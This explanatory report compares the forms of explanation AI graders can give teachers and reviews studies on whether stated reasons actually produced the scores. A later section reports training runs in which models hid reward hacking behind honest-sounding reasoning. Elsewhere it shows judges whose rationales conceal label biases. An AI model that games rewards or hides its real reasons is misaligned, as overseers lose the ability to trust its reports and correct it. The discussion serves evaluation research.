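A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The written reasons can therefore influence the score if the prompt asks for them first. Reasons written after the score can only justify a score that has already been given. Even reasons that come first may not be what determined the score.

Reasoning before grading can also make the grades a little more accurate. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, had OpenAI models grade 2,000 answers to mathematics questions by primary school pupils in Singapore. Telling GPT-4o to reason before giving a mark raised its agreement with the reference marks (kappa) from 0.85 to 0.90 on one-mark questions and from 0.79 to 0.80 on longer ones. The same instruction raised agreement by less than 0.01 for o3, which already reasons before answering.

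Models like o3 write a long reasoning trace before each answer. A developer who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 can show reviewers the whole trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what appears to be a summary. If a second model writes the summary, the reviewer depends on that model to keep the parts that matter.

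A justification written afterwards doesn't require the trace. A model, not necessarily the one that did the grading, receives the question, the answer and the score, and argues that the score is right. The same method produces a case for and against the score if the prompt asks for both sides. *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, a book chapter on education, uses the term "evaluative AI" for a variant in which the person proposes a conclusion and the system supplies evidence for and against it. A teacher would enter her own mark and see what supports or undermines it.

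A staged account requires a grader that works in steps and shows each one. Uma and colleagues built one called TC-MAG, which makes up to six calls to a model. The first picks out the relevant rules from a long document of marking guidelines, and the second turns the model solution into a rubric. Two more calls mark the answer independently. If their marks differ on any criterion, a fifth call chooses between them. The last call labels the result high or low confidence. With o3, this cost about 3.5 cents per answer, roughly twice as much as a single call that reasons first.

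The fifth call runs even when the two totals match, because matching scores can hide a disagreement about the rules. The researchers saw this in a workshop with five teachers. Two teachers had each taken one mark off an answer, one for a missing unit and the other for both the missing unit and the wrong number format. Another pupil's answer had the right unit but the same wrong format, and the first teacher gave it full marks, which a senior teacher ruled was a mistake.

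Highlighted words usually come from an older kind of grader, a classifier that learns from marked answers and outputs only a score. A separate calculation then estimates how much each word contributed to that score. In *ExASAG*, Tornqvist, Mahamud and colleagues used two methods for this calculation on answers from a data mining course. SHAP compares the classifier's output with and without a word, across many combinations of the other words. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank text to the real answer. Both methods describe the classifier's behaviour but don't explain why a word should matter.

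### One wrong grade in six formats

The student in the earlier example wrote that the plant "still respires, so the sugar gets used up and goes off as gas" and lost the carbon dioxide mark. In this version of the example, the marking guidelines contain two general notes. Note 6 requires students to name substances. Note 7 makes an exception and accepts "gas" if the answer mentions respiration. The answer does, so it deserves 4 out of 4, and the grader's 3 is wrong. The texts below are invented.

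| Format | What the teacher might see |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | "Photosynthesis stops, yes. Still respires, yes. Sugar used up, yes. 'Goes off as gas': is that carbon dioxide? Note 7 might allow it. But the point names carbon dioxide and note 6 wants substances named. So 3." |
| Justification written afterwards | "The answer shows a sound understanding of photosynthesis and respiration. However, it does not identify the gas as carbon dioxide, so it earns 3 out of 4." |
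| Summary of the reasoning | "Three points met. The gas is not named." |
| Staged account | "Guideline used: note 6, name substances. Point 4 requires: carbon dioxide. Found: 'gas'. Verdict: not met. Confidence: high." |
| Case for and against | "For 3: the student never names carbon dioxide. Against 3: the student mentions respiration, so note 7 may allow 'gas'." |
| Highlighted words | It can't **photosynthesise** in the dark but it still **respires**, so the **sugar** gets used up and goes off as gas. |

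The full reasoning contains the mistake, but real traces are much longer than this one, and the teacher would have to find the one sentence that matters. The justification is the easiest to read, but it helps the teacher least because it leaves out the exception, even though everything it says about the answer is true. The summary omits the model's stated uncertainty about note 7.

The staged account shows that the grader used only note 6. A teacher who remembers note 7 will see the mistake at once, but one who doesn't may find the account convincing. The case for and against shows her the exception if the model finds it. But the same prompt would also produce an argument against a correct grade, and she would spend time on that too. The word "gas" isn't highlighted, and she can't tell whether the classifier ignored it or never learned that it mattered.

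### Staged accounts compared with summaries

Uma and colleagues tested staged accounts and summaries on 14 primary mathematics teachers with an average of 12 years' experience. For each pupil's answer, the teacher chose whether to mark it herself or open TC-MAG's mark, which came with an explanation and the confidence label. If she opened it, she could then accept or change the mark. Each teacher worked through 16 answers with staged accounts and 16 with summaries, with 15 minutes for each set. The model o3 wrote the summaries from the staged accounts, and a senior teacher checked every summary, a step that is unlikely in daily use.

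The main result is a positive likelihood ratio of 11.5 for staged accounts and 4.60 for summaries. The measure comes from medicine, where it tells a doctor how much a positive test should raise the suspicion of disease. In this study the "test" is the teacher's decision to change a mark, and the "disease" is a wrong mark:

positive likelihood ratio = (share of wrong marks that teachers changed) ÷ (share of right marks that teachers changed)

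A ratio of 1 would mean that teachers changed right and wrong marks equally often. With staged accounts, they changed wrong marks 11.5 times as often as right ones. About one in four of the study's marks was wrong, so the odds that a mark was wrong were 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds that a changed mark had been wrong. They were 11.5 to 3, or a 79% chance, with staged accounts and 4.6 to 3, or 61%, with summaries.

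This is easy to misread as saying that staged accounts help teachers catch more errors. The breakdown shows the opposite.

| Display | Confidence label | Wrong marks changed | Right marks changed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 5% | 12.14 |
| Staged | Low | 62% | 14% | 4.58 |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% | 4.97 |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% | 1.94 |

Teachers caught slightly fewer wrong marks with staged accounts, and the ratio is higher only because they left more right marks unchanged. The interviews suggest why. One teacher said of the staged display that the AI was using the correct rubric and guideline, so its mark was probably correct. With summaries, a teacher could not tell why the grader had awarded the marks and went back to the pupil's working. Uma and colleagues see the reaction to the staged display as a sign of over-reliance.

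Which display leads to better grades depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose a teacher opens 100 high-confidence marks, of which ten are wrong, and behaves like the teachers in the study. With staged accounts, she would change about six of the wrong marks and four or five of the right ones, leaving at least nine errors. With summaries, she would also change about six wrong marks, but about twelve right ones, leaving at least fifteen errors, compared with ten if she had accepted every mark. If 25 of the marks were wrong, reviewing all 100 would reduce errors with either display.

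Fourteen teachers are too few to establish how large these differences are. The paper's breakdown of the questions covers 16 answers, the size of one set. Four of those answers had wrong marks, two with each confidence label. If both sets were like this, the teachers judged at most 28 wrong high-confidence marks per display, and the gap between 57% and 64% is two judgements. The 36% in the last row is based on at most 14 judgements.

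The gap on right high-confidence marks is based on more data, with up to 154 judgements per display and about 7 changes for staged accounts against 20 for summaries. But one or two teachers who like to re-mark everything could account for much of that gap. Uma and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratios. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the high-confidence ratio between about 5 and 27 for staged accounts and between 3 and 8 for summaries. These ranges overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because judgements by the same teacher are not independent. The study gives some reason to think that staged accounts make teachers less likely to change right marks, but almost no reason to prefer either display for catching wrong ones.

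All 14 teachers and two of the three authors worked for Geniebook, the education company that funded the research. The questions were school mathematics problems with definite answers and detailed guidelines, which make a grader's steps easier to lay out than they would be for an essay.

The teachers accepted 84% of high-confidence marks unchanged with staged accounts and 73% with summaries, yet they rated summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding. Staged accounts took a little more mental effort. Summaries were fastest on questions worth one or two marks, but on longer questions, teachers who opened a mark and then changed it took 15 to 20 seconds more with a summary. Some teachers wanted the steps for other reasons. One said she could point to where the mark came from if a parent appealed. Another had misremembered a recently changed rule about units until the display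 showed it.

An example in the paper also shows that a summary can hide a conflict between the rubric and the marking. A pupil had to find the difference between two people's monthly savings and lost a mark for leaving out the dollar sign. In the staged account, the rubric requires 3750 for Andy's savings, but the marker accepted 2300. This may be a slip in the figure, but anyone who reads both panels can see the conflict. The summary only lists 2300 as correct.

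### Explanations in words compared with highlighted words

In *When AI explains in natural language* (2025), Li, Shan and colleagues had educators grade work and write feedback with explanations in ordinary language, with highlighted important words, or with no AI support. According to a summary by the software company Claire Labs, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, those given ordinary-language explanations wrote significantly better feedback than either of the other groups. They were also much more satisfied and more willing to use the tool. Their grading accuracy improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

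A non-significant gain can mean that the explanations barely affected accuracy or that the study was too small to detect a useful effect. The summary gives neither the size of the gain nor the number of educators, so a designer can't tell which. The difference between the two outcomes still makes sense, because a sentence such as "the student does not name the gas" already provides part of a comment to the student, whether or not it helps the teacher decide if the mark is right. Claire Labs also reports that educators who had seen the AI's explanations did better on later tasks without them, which would matter for training new markers if the improvement lasts.

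In *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, however, Zeng (2022) concluded from a randomised experiment that highlighting the words an automated grader treated as important can make human grading easier. It is unclear how the graders used the highlights. They may have used them to find the relevant part of an answer, in which case the highlights in the plant example would have led the teacher away from "gas".

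### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compared more explanation formats than the other researchers in this section, but they did not study grading. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose people who could follow the explanations but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

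Each group of 25 saw a different format. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one explanation: R1's full reasoning trace, GPT-4o-mini's summary of that trace, a justification by a second model (DeepSeek V3), or arguments for and against the answer, also written after the answer was given.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
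| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, the same behaviour as in the last row would have produced false trust of about 7%. A designer therefore can't compare false trust figures from systems with different error rates.

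In Palod and colleagues' study, participants shown the full trace were just as accurate as those shown the two-sided format, at 60.4%. Those with the full trace accepted right answers 21.0 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20.8 points for the two-sided format and 6.2 for the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the two-sided format is the "only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper says only the two-sided format did both.

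Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, although the answer-only group had the highest false trust by their own measure. They attribute that group's result to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them close to guessing when they had only an answer. That seems right, but it also means that every explanation gave them some basis for judging the answer. The justification did raise acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

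People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided format. Compared with the trace, it made them more reluctant to accept any answer, right or wrong, but no better at telling the two apart. That reluctance is useful where accepting a wrong grade does more harm than re-marking a right one, as it might in a final exam. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of about seven points, as seen here, would often arise by chance.

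Teachers may also react differently from these participants. They can usually mark the answer themselves, so they may be more like the participants who said they knew the solution at once. In that small group, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 79.2% with a reasoning summary, but 61.5% with the two-sided format. Participants who thought they might solve the problem given time did better with the two-sided format (64.0%) than with the answer alone (47.4%). An argument against a correct grade may do more harm when the reviewer already knows the grade is correct. The samples are too small to be sure, but any test of a two-sided display on teachers should analyze easy and hard answers separately.

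Asking reviewers which format they find helpful would be a poor substitute for such a test. Participants rated the justification helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model wrote it and had not helped solve the problem. They rated R1's actual trace helpful in 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they did not, they judged correctly 66.7% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong and a confusing trace made people less likely to accept them.

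### Visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people, which also did not concern grading. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

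Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. For a grader, the closest thing to a source is the student's own text, which is one argument for showing evidence without the grader's reasoning. The comparison is loose, because a student's sentence still has to be judged against the rubric, unlike a web page that can settle a question of fact.

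Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied on the wrong answer less when they saw one of these explanations than when they saw no explanation. In an earlier study of 16 people thinking aloud while using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues saw participants treat such contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

A developer who uses a second model to tidy up rationales may remove one of the few warnings that reviewers notice. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, harshly prompted graders sometimes listed partial credit in the rationale and then gave a score of 0. A reviewer who sees both has an obvious reason to look again. If the rationale were shortened to "the code does not run correctly, so no marks", the same grade would look sound.

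## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the score

Suppose a grader tends to give shorter answers fewer marks. It withholds the carbon dioxide mark from a short answer about the plant, with the explanation that the student "does not name the gas". The explanation is accurate and refers to a real rubric point, so a teacher would probably accept it. But if a longer answer with the same phrase would have earned the mark, the explanation misstates why the student lost it.

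A language model can give reasons that did not produce its score, because training favours rationales that sound right to readers rather than checking them against the computation behind the score. Even when the model writes the rationale first, its score can still depend on parts of the prompt that the rationale doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that reasoning models followed hidden hints without acknowledging them.

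Researchers have often judged rationales by how they read. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of judges that explain their decisions and reports that none tested whether the explanations were faithful. The studies either measured qualities such as coherence and stability or did not evaluate the explanations at all.

Comparing a model's rationale with a human's doesn't test whether the stated reasons produced the score either. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models grade emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. They used software to measure how similar in meaning each rationale was to a human rater's. They conclude that the rationales were more alike when the model and the rater gave the same score, but their tables mostly show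 the opposite. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, though for one of the six this rests on a single email.

The measure may have missed the differences that mattered. Before comparing the texts, Hua and colleagues deleted a standard list of common words, including "not", so "names the gas" and "does not name the gas" would look much the same. They also deleted all Chinese characters, which removed anything the rationales quoted from the student's email. Even a perfect match between the texts would show only that the model gave the reasons a human would give.

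### Tests a developer can run

To find out what affected a score, a developer has to change something and grade the script again. Software can do this for hundreds of scripts, with a few extra model calls for each.

| Change | Result if the reason is faithful | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Swap an irrelevant label, such as "first attempt" and "resubmission" | The score stays the same | The score moves and the rationale doesn't mention the label |
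| Delete the passage cited for an awarded mark | The mark disappears | The mark stays, although nothing else in the answer earns it |
| Delete an uncited passage of the same length | The mark stays | The mark disappears about as often as when the cited passage goes |
| Add what the rationale says is missing | The mark appears | The grader withholds it for a new reason |
| Change nothing and run the grader again | The reason stays the same | The total stays the same but the lost mark moves between rubric points |

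The label test is useful when the prompt contains more than the student's answer, such as a name, a submission date or an earlier grade. If such a label changes the score, the simplest remedy is to stop sending it to the model. A developer can't remove an answer's length but can still test its effect. One way is to add a harmless sentence to the short answer and see whether the carbon dioxide mark comes back.

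A test that deletes the cited passage needs a control, because the deletion can leave a broken sentence and the grader may change the score because of that rather than the missing evidence. In an invented example, a developer collects 200 awarded marks, each with a quotation that the software has found in the student's answer. The grader then marks three versions of each answer.

| Version of the answer | Mark still awarded | Mark now withheld |
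|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 194 | 6 |
| Uncited passage deleted | 186 | 14 |
| Cited passage deleted | 62 | 138 |

The first row shows that the grader changes the mark 3% of the time with nothing deleted. Deleting an uncited passage raises this to 7%, and deleting the cited one raises it to 69%. The quoted passages therefore affected most of these marks. If the last row had shown 20 withheld marks instead of 138, the quoted passages would have had little effect.

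The developer should then read the 62 answers that kept the mark. Suppose that in 40 of them the student made the same point twice, so the grader was right to keep the mark. The developer should investigate the other 22 answers (11% of the sample), because nothing left in them earns the mark. The grader may be rewarding the general quality of the answer or filling in the missing step.

If deleting a passage removes the mark, the passage affected the score, but the grader may have responded to only a single word in it. To check, the developer can change "it still respires" to "it no longer respires". If the grader still awards the respiration mark, it was probably matching the word "respires".

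When the grader withholds a mark, there is no passage to delete, so the developer adds what is missing according to the rationale. If the student lost the mark for writing "gas", changing that word to "carbon dioxide" should earn it. If the grader still withholds the mark but gives a different reason, the first reason was at best part of the explanation.

Reruns can also reveal a problem if the score stays the same but the reason changes. Suppose ten runs on one answer all give 3 out of 4, but the lost mark is for carbon dioxide in six runs and for respiration in four. The model may be choosing the total first and then finding a rubric point to justify it. A reason that never changes proves less, because a model can repeat the same false reason every time.

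### What six judges did when researchers swapped the labels

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the label test on six LLM judges. Each judge read two texts, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The team used 100 pairs of factual answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of creative writing. The prompt also gave each text an invented description, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and asked again.

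They report two measures. The verdict shift rate is calculated as follows:

verdict shift rate = (share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text when it had label A and the second had label B) − (share in which it chose the first text when the labels were the other way round)

The paper's text describes this rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report the difference above. The two can differ. If a date label makes a judge switch towards the newer text in 35 of 100 pairs and towards the older one in 5, 40% of verdicts flip but the tables would report 30%.

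The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label, averaged over both arrangements. The table gives some contrasting results.

| Texts | Labels | Judge | Verdict shift | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% |
| Creative writing | 2025 or 1950 | Gemma 3 27B | 31% | 0% |
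| Creative writing | 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | 0% |
| Creative writing | Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3 235B | 74% | 13% |
| Factual answers | Black or white author | Qwen3 235B | −3% | 46% |

GPT-4o clearly favoured the factual answer with the newer date, but none of its rationales mentioned dates. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts shifted slightly more, but almost half of its rationales mentioned the date, so a reviewer could have noticed the bias. On creative writing, Gemma's verdicts still shifted by 31%, and its rationales never mentioned the date. A developer who finds that a grader's rationales mention its biases on science answers can't assume that they will on essays.

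The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Nearly half of Qwen3 235B's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the ethnicity label had almost no net effect on the model's choices. A rationale can therefore mention something that made no difference to the verdict.

Some of the shift may be sensible for factual answers, since a reader might reasonably trust a scientific explanation from 2025 over one from 1950. There is less excuse for using the date to judge a story. If the date affected the choice, the stated reason should have mentioned it.

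Two of the paper's general conclusions go beyond its results. Marioriyad and colleagues write that creative writing amplifies the biases, including the preference for newer texts, but the date shift was smaller on creative writing than on factual answers for at least five of the six judges. They also describe open-weight models as more likely to mention the labels. That is true of Gemma and Qwen, but Llama 3 70B, also open-weight, never mentioned the date.

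Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6% in either direction, and no judge mentioned the labels. With 100 pairs, shifts this small could be due to chance. A rate near zero could also result from flips in both directions that cancel out, so a developer should count the flips as well.

All six judges are old, so their rates are weak evidence of how a current grader would behave. But the test is easy to repeat, since 100 pairs require only 200 calls to the model for each pair of labels.

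### Making the grader record its evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn the label test into a general definition. Let X be the texts and C the cues that shouldn't matter, such as labels. A judge is cue-invariant if changing C while X stays fixed changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations:

P(verdict | X, C) = P(verdict | X)

E[φ(explanation) | X, C] = E[φ(explanation) | X]

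The first line means that the probability of each verdict doesn't depend on the cue. The second means that the average of φ doesn't depend on the cue either, where φ is any measurable property of an explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. The framework is causal because the researchers set the cue without changing the texts. Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, since a judge that ignores every label can still give false reasons for its verdict.

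Their experiment used labels that presented one summary of a document as the work of an LLM and the other as the output of older software that picks out sentences. In four of the five conditions, the judge saw either no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or an official-looking badge that carried no information. In the fifth, it judged with swapped labels and then saw the correct ones.

In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM, so even the "correct" labels were wrong about one of them. The paraphrasing also made the summaries nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

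The researchers compared three ways of judging. In the first, they asked the judge for a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, they also told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third was their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them, without giving a verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The scores determined the verdict.

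The table shows how often each judge preferred the summary labelled as an LLM's work, first without labels and then with the supposedly correct ones. Each case had 1,000 comparisons, and ties count as no preference.

| Judge | Direct verdict | With criteria | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
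| Mistral 7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

Naming the criteria in the prompt helped the judges recognise ties when there were no labels, but it also made labels shift their verdicts more. Listing criteria therefore does not protect against irrelevant cues, and it may give the judge more ways to justify a preference that the label created.

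Other cues had smaller effects. Padding one summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points for direct verdicts and 9 to 14 with criteria, but by no more than 2 with locked evidence. Making one summary sound more confident had a similar effect. Students pad their answers and write confidently about things they don't know, so these results are more relevant to grading than the results for labels.

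The remedy looks very effective, but the test was easy to pass because a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels. With locked evidence and no labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, which was usually right for these summaries. The paper also compares summaries of clearly different quality, but it doesn't separate the three methods there, so it is unclear whether judges with locked evidence can still recognise better work. All five judges were small models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

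Its account of the swapped labels is also inconsistent. The main text says direct verdicts hardly moved towards the misleading labels, while the appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring. The appendix's description fits better with the fifth condition, in which the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts after seeing the correct labels. With locked evidence, they changed 5% to 22%.

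The evidence about the explanations is even weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that misleading labels led judges to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. But on the paper's scale, the reported distances would mean the old and new explanations were almost opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both defend the same verdict.

The idea is still worth trying in a grader. The most reliable way to lock the evidence is to use two separate calls and give the second only the rubric and the quoted passages. The score then can't depend directly on the student's name, the length of the answer or anything else left out of the second call. AutoSCORE also extracts evidence first, but it doesn't guarantee this because its scoring call includes the original answer.

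In this design, a student loses the mark if the first call misses a passage. A label may also influence which evidence the first call selects, so the developer should swap labels in that call and check whether the quotations change.

### Penalties can make a model hide its reasons

A developer who finds that a grader favours long answers might train it with a penalty for any rationale that mentions length. The grader could learn to stop mentioning length while still giving longer answers higher scores.

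Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar result in a training run. The model could earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly (reward hacking), and a penalty for this affected its written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

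This was a small run that did not produce a released model, and the model wasn't grading anything. But a developer could put the same pressure on a grader by rewarding rationales that teachers like, since teachers are unlikely to approve of one that gives length as a reason for a high score. It is safer to reward only the accuracy of the scores. A developer who trains rationales to please readers should not treat them as evidence of how the grader works.

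Models can also learn to hide shortcuts under other kinds of pressure. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written.

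### Whether human markers do any better

People's stated reasons may not be faithful either. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often can't say accurately what drove their own judgements. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, set out to audit the explanations of human markers. In their data, ten expert tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors marked each story on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and linked passages in the story to each criterion.

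The paper concludes that the scores on the criteria are central to explaining the total, while the cited passages "may function primarily as post-hoc justifications". To reach this conclusion, Talsania and colleagues reconstructed each total from its explanation, then removed parts of the explanation to see how much the reconstruction changed. Their formula calculates the support for each criterion as follows:

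support = (sum of marks ÷ maximum marks, counted once for each cited passage) ÷ (number of cited passages)

The fraction inside the sum is the same for every passage, so averaging it changes nothing. Suppose a tutor gives 3 marks out of 4 for characters and cites three passages. The support is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 with two passages or one. A separate rule sets it to zero when there are none. The finding that passages hardly matter is therefore built into the formula, because removing some of them can't change the reconstructed score, whatever the tutors were thinking when they cited them.

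Removing a whole criterion lowers the score because the reconstruction is a weighted sum and loses one of its terms. In the paper's further check, removing description, theme or characters lowered the score by about 25%, while removing the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%. But the researchers had sorted the criteria into these two groups by how much their removal lowered the score, so the check repeats the result it was meant to confirm. No tutor regraded a story with a passage missing, and the paper gives no figures for removing passages.

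Its other results are more informative, though at least one analysis covers only 183 gradings of 50 stories. In that analysis, differences between tutors accounted for about 7% of the variation in total marks. The number of passages cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation. This low figure is unsurprising, because tutors can cite a passage for being good or bad.

The audit therefore doesn't show whether the tutors' citations were faithful. An experiment could test this by randomly giving some tutors the full story and others a version without the passage that earlier tutors had cited, or by swapping the labels on the stories. Until researchers run such tests on people and models with the same texts, nobody can say whether people or models give more faithful reasons.

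Under Ofqual's rule, an examiner whose mark is reasonable doesn't also have to prove what led to it. For a single grade, it seems fair to hold an automated grader to the same standard.

There are good reasons to test an automated grader more thoroughly than a human examiner before a school adopts it. A developer can have the grader mark a hundred slightly different versions of the same answer, each without any record of the others, while a human examiner would remember the earlier versions. One model may also mark every script in an exam, so a hidden preference for long answers would affect every student, rather than only those whose scripts went to a particular examiner.

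### What an unfaithful citation is still good for

In the example of the short answer, the grader withheld the carbon dioxide mark because of the answer's length but gave the words "goes off as gas" as the reason. The teacher sees those words beside the rubric point, decides that they earn the mark, and corrects the grade without learning about the length bias. She needed only the right rubric point and the student's exact words to do this, so a citation can be verifiable even when it isn't faithful to the grader's actual reason.

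A quoted sentence can likewise confirm an awarded mark, even if the grader really gave it because the answer was long.

An unfaithful citation is much less useful to the developer, since rewording the carbon dioxide point won't remove the length bias. But the marks that teachers overturn are still useful, because the developer could discover the bias by comparing those marks with the length of the answers.

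Citations can also hide a bias in what the grader chooses to quote. Suppose two essays have the same three weaknesses, and the grader is told that one is by a top student. It quotes one weakness from that essay and scores the essay 3 for argument, then quotes all three from the other essay and scores it 2. The quotations are genuine and the criticisms are fair, so a teacher who checks the essays one at a time may accept both scores. Separate yes-or-no points leave less room for this bias, because the grader has to judge each weakness in both essays. With a single score from 0 to 3, the developer would have to swap which essay is attributed to the top student and grade both again to find the bias.

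## How much reviewers read, and what longer explanations do to their judgement

A teacher with 200 essays and a rubric of six points has 1,200 verdicts to review. If the grader explains each verdict in 60 words, she has 72,000 words to read, which takes five hours at 240 words a minute. If it gives a 15-word quotation for each instead, she has 18,000 words, or 75 minutes of reading.

Neither figure includes the essays themselves. At 500 words each, the essays would take her about seven hours to read, so the rationales add almost three-quarters to her reading time. The rationales for a single essay take 90 seconds to read, and she gains nothing unless they shorten her marking by at least that much. The mathematics teachers in Uma and colleagues' study had less than a minute for each answer, including the time to mark it.

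She would also spend most of the five hours reading explanations of correct grades. If one essay in ten has a wrong score, she can make at most 20 useful corrections, or one for every 15 minutes of reading. If one in fifty does, each correction takes at least 75 minutes of reading, so she has less reason to read the explanations when the grader is more accurate.

The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, because she also needs time to check each quotation against its rubric point.

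### Short explanations that add up

*The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that ran into this problem at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. The prototype uses GPT-4o to score short student essays one criterion at a time and briefly explain each score.

The display grew as the team consulted people about it. Eight experts in educational technology saw a version with only explanations and asked for information about the grader's past performance and its confidence in each score. Seven interface researchers then asked for the confidence to be shown as a graph, and for a box that the teacher must tick to confirm each score. The prototype that seven teaching assistants later tried included an explanation, references to course materials, a confidence graph and a panel on how the system had calculated its confidence.

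Four of the seven assistants objected to the workload because the explanations, though each was short, together took too long to read. One assistant expected to save no time. Every addition had a sensible reason, but the experts who wanted more information were commenting on a design that people like the assistants would have to use.

Three assistants did expect to save time on language and referencing style. One said of those scores, "You can almost blindly accept it." All three still preferred to save time there after hearing that the grader had agreed with human markers less often on language than on content, so they would have relaxed their checks where the grader was weaker. The tick box was meant to discourage this, but reviewers could tick it without reading the text beside it.

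These opinions come from one session with a prototype that did not fully work, and Keulemans and colleagues did not time anyone. The session shows that explanations can put reviewers off, but it does not show how much of them a reviewer would read in a real marking period.

### Why people skip the check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem themselves against the risk of accepting a wrong answer from the AI, perhaps without noticing. Researchers have often blamed over-reliance on mental habits instead, such as a tendency to trust any answer that comes with reasons. If people do weigh effort against risk, an explanation makes checking worthwhile only if it saves effort, which is Fok and Weld's condition. On this account, many experiments found no benefit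 from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four possible exits led out of each maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions, including any mistakes they would have made without help.

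| What changed | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
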